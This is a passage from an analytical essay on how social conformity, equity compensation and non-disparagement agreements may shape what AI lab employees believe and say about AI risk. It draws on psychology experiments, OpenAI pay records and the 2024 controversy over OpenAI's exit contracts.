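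Asch's most useful result for lab employees is that students made only about a quarter as many errors when one other member of the group gave the right answer. A safety researcher on a team of other safety researchers has many such allies. A worried newcomer who joins a product group alone is much closer to the position of Asch's students who had no ally, and would gain most from Expert 4's advice to keep worried friends.

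Other experiments test whether people persuade themselves. In a common design, participants write an essay in favour of something they oppose. According to cognitive dissonance theory, their attitudes should move towards the essay, and should move further if they felt free to refuse, because they then can't tell themselves they had to write it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories. Those who wrote against their own position ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, but stressing to them that they were free to refuse made no significant difference.

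Arguing for a position did shift people's attitudes, but the expected sign that discomfort caused the shift did not appear. This weakens one of the more popular explanations of how lab staff might stop worrying. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because writing a short essay creates far less tension than pursuing a career you suspect endangers everyone.

Experts can be swayed by their own arguments, though perhaps less than students are. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied practised debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random, so selection can't explain a difference between the teams. Debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved towards their assigned side, and they became more confident that their side had the better case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour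 of hearing both sides, and when the researchers multiplied the payment for accurate answers by ten.

This experiment applies best to AI labs because debaters are skilled at picking apart arguments and had every opportunity to hear the other side. It suggests that an employee who regularly defends the lab's strategy to job candidates or policymakers will come to find it more convincing. But a safety researcher may also have to argue for the danger to colleagues who doubt it. If people come to believe what they argue for, that part of the job should make her more worried. The experiment also measured opinions about motions the debaters had just received, and someone with a settled, published view of AI risk might move much less. A researcher may also spend three years at a lab, far longer than any debate.

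### Evidence, persuasion and pressure from outside

People who defend lab jobs can accept all of this and still deny that it explains why staff are less worried. They can point out that insiders see things outsiders don't. An employee can watch a safety method fail on one model and work on the next, ask the person who built it why, and run the test again herself. An outside critic usually has only a published summary, and may be relying on a picture of AI systems that is several years old. Talking with well-informed colleagues is also one of the main ways people learn a technical subject, so we should expect a newcomer's views to move somewhat towards theirs in a good workplace. If she avoided their influence altogether, she would lose much of the benefit of working there.

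This reply is strong when the belief is about how present systems behave. It is weaker when the belief is about whether methods will keep working on systems far more capable than today's, because nobody inside a lab has seen those either. It also can't explain a case like Ruth's.

Safety staff can also influence their colleagues. Hilton reports that some OpenAI employees became motivated by existential risk after joining, which is evidence that this sometimes happens. People outside the labs have also found machine-learning researchers willing to listen. Marius Hobbhahn talked to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety over several years (his account also appeared in the *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)*). He found them increasingly open to the arguments. They were more interested in technical discussion than in alarm, and they responded better when he explained the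 problem than when he tried to convert them. A safety researcher at a lab can have such conversations every week.

The forum post *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* argues that one effective altruist who joins a company with 1,000 people, duties to investors and rivals to beat will not influence it, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". The post does grant that trying to shape the industry's culture made some sense when the labs were small.

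A newcomer's view of risk can shift far more than her colleagues' views simply because they outnumber her. Suppose she puts the risk at 40 per cent and joins 999 people who put it at 10 per cent, and over a few years everybody moves halfway to the company average of 10.03 per cent. She drops to about 25 per cent, while each colleague rises by 0.015 of a percentage point. The average stays the same because her colleagues' small increases add up to her decrease. But nobody at the company now puts the risk at 40 per cent, and a person who did would be far more likely to object to a launch than 999 people who are barely more worried than before.

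The calculation assumes that everyone is equally persuasive and talks to everyone else, which is never true in a company. A very worried head of research may change hundreds of people's minds, which is presumably why Expert 4 recommended senior roles for lobbying. A small team can also keep its own views if its members mostly talk to each other. Safety researchers have usually thought about the risk much more than their colleagues, so they may well win an argument about it while adopting the local opinion on other subjects, as Vaniver suspected they do at lunch. One reply to *Selling out to AI companies is bad, period* counted influence over other employees' views among the benefits of lab work, but added that the benefits do not necessarily outweigh the drawbacks.

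People outside labs face social pressure too. Sam Clarke, in another post from the week of the 80,000 Hours survey, complained that when people were asked for their AI timelines (their estimates of when very advanced AI will arrive), they often didn't say whether they had worked out the answer themselves or taken it from someone else. This could make a borrowed estimate seem better supported than it was, and lead groups of effective altruists to settle on the same date without good reason. Clarke recommended that people with no independent impression always name the person they were deferring to. The same rule would help inside a lab, where it would show Ruth that her five opinions all came from one source.

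Someone who works for an organisation devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, and lives with friends who do the same, might also lose her sense of purpose and some of her friends if she decided that the danger was small. When insiders and outsiders disagree, social pressure could therefore have shifted both groups' views in opposite directions, and the size of the disagreement doesn't indicate which group the pressure has misled more.

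### Whether to join anyway

Critics who advise against every job at a frontier lab (one building the most advanced models) think institutional pressure can distort what employees think, do and say. Much of their argument is that labs have commercial reasons to prefer safety research that also improves their products. They cite training models on human feedback, which made chatbots marketable. A researcher might keep her original estimate of the risk for some time while choosing problems that suit the company. If those are also the problems on which progress comes quickly, she may conclude that the whole task of making AI safe is easier than she had thought.

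Critics argue that an employee who wants to steer a lab towards caution has to gain influence without adopting the lab's outlook, push it to act against its financial interest, and withstand the backlash. They point to safety-focused staff who have left OpenAI, some to avoid bias and do better work elsewhere, others because they lacked support. These departures are good evidence that influencing a lab is hard, but weaker evidence that labs change people's convictions, because someone who leaves to protect her judgement can still recognise the threat to it. The critics also accept that some of the people who founded the labs out of concern for safety have neither left nor given in.

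Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He worried about echo chambers because he believed people in general are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they readily absorb beliefs from those around them. He also took seriously the complaint that Anthropic was attracting too many of the field's safety researchers, which could lead to groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He accepted that joining would add to the problem.

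He went partly to learn. For years he had written about AI development from a distance, and he wanted closer contact with how it worked in practice and with the people most likely to carry out alignment plans. He felt lucky to have worked out and published many of his main views before joining any AI company. He also intended to arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave, much as Expert 10 had advised.

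Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic, thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that technology like the company's would destroy humanity's entire future. He believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there. He thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and setting out the most promising plan he knew had made him more pessimistic. He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies go ahead given what they currently know. He hoped that if he came to believe joining had been a mistake, he would simply admit it and leave.

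Carlsmith's example shows that a person can take a lab job with very serious worries, but it can't show whether those worries will last, because he wrote the post before he started. He and the critics disagree mainly about how far someone can trust her own judgement after she has joined. The critics expect most people who join to become as unable as the labs to notice that their efforts are failing and stop, which would make a promise to leave worth little. Carlsmith was more willing to trust his future conclusions. But if a workplace can distort an employee's judgement, it can also distort her judgement of whether that has happened. Keeping in touch with outsiders then helps only if she still gives their objections some weight.

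Other people can check a researcher's later views against a record written before joining. The week before she joined the lab, Ruth could have written down which results would lower her estimate from 30 per cent, and roughly by how much. Three years later, a friend could have compared that list with what she had seen. Carlsmith's essays can serve some of the same purpose. If he publishes a much lower estimate, readers can look up what he thought in 2025 and ask whether his new reasons would have persuaded him then.

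## Pay and equity

An AI lab's employees have three financial reasons to stay on good terms with their employer. Those with high salaries may have to take a pay cut if they leave. Employees who resign or are dismissed lose their unvested equity. And any equity they hold is worth more when the company succeeds and less when its reputation suffers.

Salary and unvested equity would mainly affect what people say, since an employee can protect both by staying quiet, whatever she believes. Owning shares could also change what she believes, through motivated reasoning. A researcher who resigns no longer has a salary or unvested equity to protect, but she still has a financial interest in the company until she sells her shares.

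### How OpenAI paid its staff before and after 2019

OpenAI paid a few of its first researchers very large salaries. As a non-profit, it had to release tax filings that named its best-paid staff, and the figures appear in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The selection below includes people who worked on safety or later helped found Anthropic.

| Year | Employee | Pay from the non-profit | Pay from related organisations |
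| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Ilya Sutskever | $1,900,000 | $0 |
| 2016 | John Schulman | $275,000 | $0 |
| 2018 | Ilya Sutskever | $175,000 | $0 |
| 2018 | Dario Amodei | $384,167 | $0 |
| 2019 | Chris Olah | $286,073 | $133,485 |
| 2020 | Jacob Hilton | $114,803 | $118,890 |

Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, had turned down offers worth several times his pay there, according to The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*. OpenAI employed 52 people in 2016 and spent more than $7 million on their pay and benefits. The average without Sutskever was about $100,000, though some employees may have worked only part of the year.

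OpenAI had trouble keeping people on these terms. In January 2018 its co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that the organisation was losing staff "pretty much only on comp [compensation]". OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal dispute with Musk.

The capped-profit company of March 2019 let OpenAI offer more. It started with around 100 employees, who signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their own returns. OpenAI gave staff "profit participation units" instead of ordinary shares or options. Sherwood News compares these units to a claim on the company's profits. In a Stanford talk posted by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme, an OpenAI speaker said that people who joined earlier had a higher cap on their returns. An employee whose units have reached the cap gains nothing more when the company's value rises. The exact terms are hard to establish.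 The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* traced how OpenAI negotiated caps with investors, but its author could not work out how employee equity functioned.

Part of the staff's pay moved to the new company too. About half of Hilton's 2020 pay came from related organisations. ProPublica's figures don't list the units' value separately, so they probably understate what staff stood to gain after 2019.

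When OpenAI announced the change, TechCrunch wrote that readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to it. But the prospect of profit had already influenced two of its leaders. In September 2017, while negotiating with Musk over a possible for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Sam Altman that they had let the idea of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions. They said they had not pushed back on control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" and admitted that they had not fully said what they thought.

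This is unusually direct evidence, because the two men were describing the effect of money on their own judgement, before the equity even existed. However, they were founders bargaining over a company, which is different from being a safety researcher with a standard job offer. Money was also only part of their explanation. They said they had kept some concerns to themselves because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

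The email also complicates any comparison of OpenAI's staff before and after they had equity. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the organisation had been discussing the new structure with everyone involved for more than a year. If so, staff could have expected equity by early 2018, and any effect on their candour might have started then.

### What one public criticism might cost

Suppose Nadia, a safety researcher, joined a lab a year ago and received $2 million of equity that vests in four equal yearly parts. She now owns $0.5 million, and $1.5 million has yet to vest. She wants to publish a criticism of the lab and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will dismiss her for it. Her expected loss is 20 per cent of $1.5 million, or $300,000. If the lab can also take back vested equity, as some contracts have allowed, the whole $2 million is at risk and her expected loss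 is $400,000.

The expected cost of criticism falls the longer Nadia stays. After three years, only $0.5 million of her equity remains unvested, and the same criticism has an expected cost of $100,000. She may therefore decide to publish later, and if many people reason as she does, criticism should come disproportionately from long-serving staff and people who have just passed a vesting date. But if the lab can take back vested equity, waiting doesn't help her, because the expected cost stays at $400,000. New grants and a rising share price also keep the cost up. If the company's value had tripled during her first year, her unvested equity would be worth $4.5 million and the expected cost would be $900,000.

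In this calculation, Nadia stands to lose much less through her equity than through dismissal. If her criticism lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, her $2 million stake would shrink by $20,000. The value would have to fall by 15 per cent to cost her as much as the risk of dismissal, and few employees could cause that with one essay. Her equity therefore gives her little reason to keep quiet deliberately. If it affects her, it probably does so by making her more willing to believe that the company is careful.

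The calculation leaves out the salary she would lose while looking for another job, as well as her reasons to publish. If she thinks the lab might cause a catastrophe, $300,000 may seem trivial. But one essay is unlikely to prevent a catastrophe, and she would bear the whole financial loss herself.

### Experiments on self-interest and judgement

The best-known experiments on how a financial stake affects judgement use a simulated lawsuit. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) randomly assigned 98 business students to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded, and they were rewarded for accuracy. Each pair then had half an hour to settle while legal fees mounted, and the result counted towards their course grades.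 On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were $21,783 higher than the defendants', a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. Thirty-five per cent of the pairs failed to settle.

Half of the pairs also had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and 4 per cent of them failed to settle. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. If the same is true at AI labs, knowing that equity can distort her judgement gives a researcher little protection. She might do better to write out the strongest case that her employer is being reckless.

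It also matters when people learn which side they are on. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes an experiment in which some participants learned their role before reading the evidence and others learned it afterwards. Among pairs who knew their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of pairs who read the evidence first. The two sides' predictions were also closer in the pairs who read first. Babcock and Loewenstein concluded that the bias arises because people who already have a side evaluate the evidence selectively as they read it.

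Someone who studied AI risk for years before joining a lab, as Carlsmith did, is like the participants who read the evidence first, while a graduate who first thinks hard about the question as an employee is like the others. But early study helps only with evidence that existed at the time, and both researchers will have equity when results from the next generation of models arrive.

The lawsuit experiments can't isolate the effect of money, because the students had to argue for a side as well as profit from it. A safety researcher has a financial stake but isn't supposed to be the company's advocate. The students' stakes were also tiny by comparison and lasted only about an hour. But the students had an incentive to guess accurately, which a lab employee estimating the chance of a catastrophe usually lacks. Experience may not cure the bias, since Babcock and Loewenstein also found it in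 a field study of professional negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Auditors are a closer parallel, since a company pays them to judge its accounts much as a lab pays safety researchers to judge its models. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described a study in which 139 professional auditors read five ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and others imagined working for a different company. The first group was about 30 per cent more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules.

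No client was paying these auditors, so an imaginary relationship was enough to affect their professional judgement. The study can't show how much a real stake would add. It also can't show whether safety researchers lean the same way, since many took the job expecting to find problems. But their work has many ambiguous cases, such as a test result that might mean a model is deceptive or might only reflect the question's wording.

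### Stock options and whistleblowing

The nearest evidence on how equity affects what employees say comes from companies accused of falsifying their accounts. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether such companies gave ordinary staff more stock options. An option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth more when the share price rises. Exposing false accounts will probably lower the share price, which gives employees with options a reason to keep quiet.

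Call and colleagues studied 663 firms that faced lawsuits for misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They found that the firms granted more options during the alleged misreporting than similar firms did, and more than in other years. Fortune (2017) put the increase at 14 per cent. Among these firms, those that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

This fits the idea that stock options keep employees quiet, but companies did not grant the options at random. A company with an inflated share price may use options because they are a cheap way to pay people. Companies that grant many options may also have more contented staff, or may have hidden the fraud better. In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and found it puzzling in several respects.

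*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when companies increased option pay for ordinary staff, they also did more to make their profits look better, mostly through real business decisions, such as when to spend money, and less through accounting estimates. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring, and two alternative explanations, a shortage of cash and overvalued shares, did not account for it. This makes it more plausible that options change how employees behave, but the study measured how companies managed their profits, and staff could do more of that without anyone suppressing a complaint.

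Equity might also encourage people to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents the argument that shareholders benefit in the long run when someone stops a fraud before it grows, so employees who own stock should be more willing to report it. It also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found less whistleblowing among people with unrestricted stock. Someone who can sell at any time has less reason to care about the company's distant future. By this reasoning, a lab employee who can't sell for years has a financial motive to help prevent a disaster. Raising the problem inside the company would usually protect the value of her stock better than going to a journalist.

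AI labs also differ from fraudulent companies in how criticism affects the share price. Exposing fraud lowers a price that the fraud had inflated. A warning that AI could kill everyone might instead raise the price, if investors take it as a sign that the technology is powerful. Equity should therefore discourage people from saying that their own lab is careless much more than from saying that AI is dangerous. A count of public warnings that combined the two could miss this effect.

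### Outside offers, savings and pledges

Many safety researchers could earn as much elsewhere, which weakens the threat of dismissal. Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google are all trying to poach top AI staff. If a rival would replace all of Nadia's unvested equity, she would lose little by being dismissed, apart from the trouble of moving. If it would replace half, her expected loss would fall from $300,000 to $150,000.

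However, the employers who can match a lab's pay are mostly other labs. An offer from one of them makes it easier for Nadia to criticise the company she is leaving, but her next salary and grant will depend on the same industry. A rival may also hesitate to hire someone who has just criticised her last employer in public. The argument is stronger for well-known researchers with several offers than for a junior employee whose first job was at a lab.

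Wealth can also make researchers more independent. A researcher who has sold $3 million of shares can live for years without a salary, and the next million will probably matter less to her than the first. So equity might keep people quiet while it vests and free them to speak afterwards. But this works only if they can sell, since valuable shares in a private company don't cover living expenses until then. Some people also spend more as they earn more and never feel secure, which is one reason to take Expert 10's advice about avoiding financial dependence before the money arrives.

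Some owners intend to give most of their equity away. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth, and Fore cites a Forbes estimate that each is worth over $3.7 billion. Each could still keep about $740 million. The same pledge would cut Nadia's share of the $300,000 expected loss to $60,000, and her chosen charities would bear the other $240,000.

A pledge to donate equity makes personal greed a less likely motive, but an employee who plans to fund malaria treatment or AI safety research with her shares still has a reason to hope their price rises. Her motivated reasoning could even be harder to spot, because she can truthfully tell herself that the money isn't for her.

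People without equity may also have an interest in the company. Altman owned no equity in OpenAI when Fore wrote, and his 2024 salary was $76,001, but his power and reputation as chief executive depended on the company's success.

### Larger sums by 2026, and Jacob Coxon's departure

Equity awards are much larger than when OpenAI first offered them. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fore. The nearest precedent was Google before it went public in the early 2000s, where the average was about $250,000 in today's money. One venture investor told Fortune that research scientists at a large start-up could receive grants of $2 million to $4 million, which puts Nadia's $2 million at the low end.

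The value of existing equity has risen too. In 2024 some OpenAI shareholders were negotiating to sell at a price that valued the company at $103 billion, according to Sherwood News. By February 2026 its reported valuation was $830 billion, about eight times as much. New share issues and any caps would have reduced individual employees' gains, but someone who joined before 2024 could easily have far more at stake than she expected at the time. OpenAI was also reportedly planning to go public, which would give thousands of employees a way to sell.

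Few estimates of individual safety researchers' wealth are public. One exception is Chris Olah, who studies how AI models work internally, though his case is extreme. OpenAI and its related organisations paid him about $420,000 in 2019. Forbes now estimates that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Olah, is worth more than $3.7 billion.

Walker reported in December 2025, in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, that OpenAI had also dropped its vesting "cliff", the initial period before new staff begin to own any of their equity. An employee who becomes alarmed after four months can now leave with a small part of her grant instead of nothing, but she still gives up the much larger unvested part.

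Anthropic staff had to stay for six months before any stock vested. Jacob Coxon resigned after four months, in September 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and so gave up all his stock. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. This was capabilities work, so he was not a safety researcher. He accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

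Coxon presented the lost equity as a reason to believe him, since he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. That is a good answer to the claim that such warnings are marketing. He still owned equity in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, against his own financial interest. The OpenAI equity may also have made it easier to give up the Anthropic grant, in which case his departure supports the idea that wealth makes people more independent.

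His resignation shows that a vesting date two months away doesn't keep everyone from leaving. Colleagues with similar fears may have stayed for the money, but his case can't show how many, because people who stay for that reason don't announce it. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left other labs over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. If so, vesting may have delayed some of those departures, but a person can also take years to become worried enough to leave.

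Some people who still had jobs to lose also spoke up. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A senior researcher at a company that tolerates such remarks may face little risk of dismissal. If Nadia put that risk at 1 per cent instead of 20, her expected loss on the same unvested $1.5 million would be $15,000.

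## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

In a comment on Hilton's August 2022 post, Vaniver, who had answered the LessWrong question about OpenAI two years earlier, complained that the company's non-disparagement agreements made an absence of criticism less reassuring. Few people outside the company knew what the agreements contained until the documents became public in May 2024.

### How an agreement changes the meaning of silence

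Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a lab has a serious safety problem. Maya has just left the lab and would know. If there is a problem, she will criticise the lab in public with probability 0.6. If there isn't, the probability is 0.2, because people also leave over smaller grievances. Months pass and she says nothing. The chance of that was 0.4 with a problem and 0.8 without one, so the outsider's estimate should fall to 33 per cent:

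(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.33

Now suppose Maya signed an agreement not to criticise the lab, which raises the probability that she stays silent to 0.9 if there is a problem and 0.95 if there isn't. The same calculation now puts the chance of a problem, given her silence, at about 49 per cent, so the outsider learns almost nothing from it.

The outsider can correct for the agreement only if he knows about it. If he wrongly assumes that Maya is free to speak, his estimate will be 33 per cent when it should be near 49. If he thinks she is equally likely to have signed or not, his estimate should be about 43 per cent.

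The mistake gets worse when many people are silent. If ten former employees were free to speak and decided independently, their silence would lower the estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten had signed agreements, it should fall only to 37 per cent. Former colleagues talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent and the true gap would be smaller. But an outsider who had never heard of the agreements could still become very confident without good reason.

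### What the two kinds of agreement forbid

Staff normally sign a non-disclosure agreement when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. Labs have good reasons to want one. A competitor that learned a lab's training methods could copy them without paying for the research. Someone who knew how the lab guarded its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could help a thief. Some findings are also too dangerous to publish, such as a phrase that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. One reader of the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* supported contracts that stop insights about AI capabilities from spreading, but opposed those that stop people from criticising AI organisations.

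A non-disparagement agreement usually comes at the end of a job. In exchange for severance pay, the employee gives up legal claims against the company and promises not to criticise it, sometimes indefinitely. The need for confidentiality doesn't justify this promise, because the non-disclosure agreement already protects the company's secrets.

Companies have ordinary reasons to ask for non-disparagement agreements. A dismissed employee may know only part of why he lost his job, and the company may not be able to answer him without exposing private matters about his colleagues. That is a fair argument for limiting what he says about his dismissal, but a poor one for a lifetime ban on saying that a lab is careless with a technology its own leaders call dangerous.

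A confidentiality clause can also block most useful criticism. The General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff counted policies, strategies, forecasts, staffing and operational procedures as proprietary information. If a researcher reports that her team asked for a month to test a model and got a week, she has arguably disclosed an operational procedure. Even if no non-disparagement agreement stops her from calling the lab reckless, the confidentiality clause could stop her from giving the evidence that would persuade people.

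People still disagree about where confidentiality ends. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn for mishandling sensitive information, a reason the employees called a pretext.

### OpenAI's exit documents

Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike at first said only that he had resigned. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) linked the general silence of former staff to an exit agreement she had seen. But Leike publicly criticized the company on the day her article appeared, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

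The documents had two parts. In a letter, OpenAI told the departing employee that she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested units. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. OpenAI's General Release included that promise and several others:

- She could not make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements.
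- She had to keep the terms secret forever, except from her immediate family, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser.
- If she broke these promises, she would owe OpenAI damages, and the company could also recover her equity and its legal costs.
- Disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco, although either side could ask a court for an injunction.

In exchange, she kept the equity that had already vested. This is the main difference from an ordinary severance agreement, in which the company offers something new and an employee who refuses loses only that. The release still let her report to government agencies, disclose sexual harassment and exercise her rights under American labour law.

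The letter gave her 60 days to sign the release, but the release itself became void if she didn't sign it within seven. In Piper's second article, Vox published emails in which OpenAI representatives resisted requests for more time. OpenAI warned one employee who asked for two more weeks that not signing could affect their equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". According to Piper, most people gave in.

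After one former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped its threat that he could lose his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers. These are occasional sales through which staff of a private company turn their shares into cash. Shares he could never sell would be worth little to him while OpenAI stayed private, yet the company could still truthfully say it had not taken them.

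### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit contract. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Davies (2024) reported in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* that Kokotajlo had also implied on a blog that not signing had cost him a large sum.

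His refusal is strong evidence that he meant his criticism, since he expected to lose a lot of money by keeping the freedom to make it. It also let him say publicly that the agreement existed, which anyone who signed had promised not to do. His refusal doesn't show that the people who signed were hiding similar views. Some may have had nothing to criticise, and others may have thought one more critical post was not worth losing most of their savings.

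Kokotajlo probably lost less than he expected. Within about a month of his departure, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement.

### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources took this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality". The next day Sam Altman acknowledged the provision, apologised and wrote that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

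The documents make that account harder to accept. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023, was on the papers of the holding company for staff equity, where Vox found several passages that let OpenAI take back equity or block its sale. The signatures show that both men had the opportunity to find out about these terms, but they don't prove that either man knew, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely.

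On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* quoted its promise not to cancel any vested units. OpenAI also said it would stop enforcing the non-disparagement terms and remove them from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company and the employee had promised not to criticise each other.

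OpenAI maintained that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. If that is true, any effect the contracts had on speech came only from the threat to do so. The promise also left OpenAI in control of tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that the company didn't expect this to change, which is weaker than a promise never to exclude critics.

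### How many people signed, and how many OpenAI released

No public count of signatures exists. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed some former staff in the weeks after Piper's articles and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being free of the agreement after signing it. The paper raised the concern that OpenAI may have quietly left important people out, and it expressed particular concern about former staff who now evaluated or regulated AI, such as Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute and Jade Leung at its British counterpart.

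The list was a guess about who might be bound. Geoffrey Irving, another official at the British institute, was on it until he reported that he had never signed, and the authors removed two others for the same reason. They also noted that Evan Hubinger, who later publicly agreed with Coxon as an Anthropic researcher, was not bound. Someone's silence about a contract is therefore poor evidence that they signed it.

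Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had widely withdrawn the agreements. About half a dozen people she had spoken to before the release later told her they had been released, and many others confirmed this. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. Those who had signed earlier did not reliably get the email, but could get a release by asking OpenAI's human resources. People who contact a journalist aren't a random sample of former staff, but Piper saw no pattern among them that would have let OpenAI release these people while leaving most others bound, and she thought anyone left out would probably have told her.

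Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing a majority of its past employees. Hundreds had probably signed, and OpenAI had probably freed most of them by mid-2024, with a small group still under mutual agreements. Piper included Sutskever in that group and thought the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI probably belonged to it too. If so, the people best placed to compare the two labs had promised not to criticise OpenAI.

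The secrecy clause helps explain why so few people announced their release. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email lifting the ban on criticism, but noticed that it did not lift the ban on mentioning the agreement and had to ask permission before saying anything. OpenAI told others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is less than a formal release. Jacob Hilton, who had also signed and been released, added that most people avoid attaching their names to a controversy and that most had no wish to disparage their former employer.

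As in Maya's case, a release makes someone's silence informative again only if outsiders know about it. The post therefore asked everyone free of such agreements to say so publicly. The idea came from "warrant canaries", statements by internet companies that they have received no secret government orders. A company that receives one takes its statement down, and readers can infer why. One commenter pointed out that warrant canaries depend on legal limits to a government's power to make people lie, and that a private contract might be able to require the false statement.

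### How far the contracts held people back

A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, described signing the release. They had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting their decisions. Signing probably still had some effect, because they wanted labs to see them as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information.

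The same commenter nevertheless thought that many researchers felt unable to share their criticisms beyond a few trusted people. The commenter attributed this mainly to confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over people who work with them, and researchers' wish to remain neutral experts. Someone in this position has a reason to deny that a contract or money swayed them, so the denial calls for some caution. But the commenter also volunteered that they had held back, which is an awkward admission for an evaluator of AI labs.

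Hilton thought that OpenAI would have looked terrible if it had sued anyone, so the contract's effect depended mostly on how each person felt about it. Some may have felt quite constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause. Critics answered that the public can't tell whether such a promise influences someone, and that anyone who evaluates AI companies should disclose it either way.

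If the METR evaluator is right, Piotr might not resume his criticism within days of his release. He would still have confidentiality obligations, and he might not want to harm former colleagues.

### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024 Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had left the company in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed one. He had received cash for signing and had no equity for Anthropic to threaten. In hindsight he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing the payment. When he asked Anthropic to release him, it allowed him to criticize the company and to disclose the agreement.

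Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and the company had been removing the terms since June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

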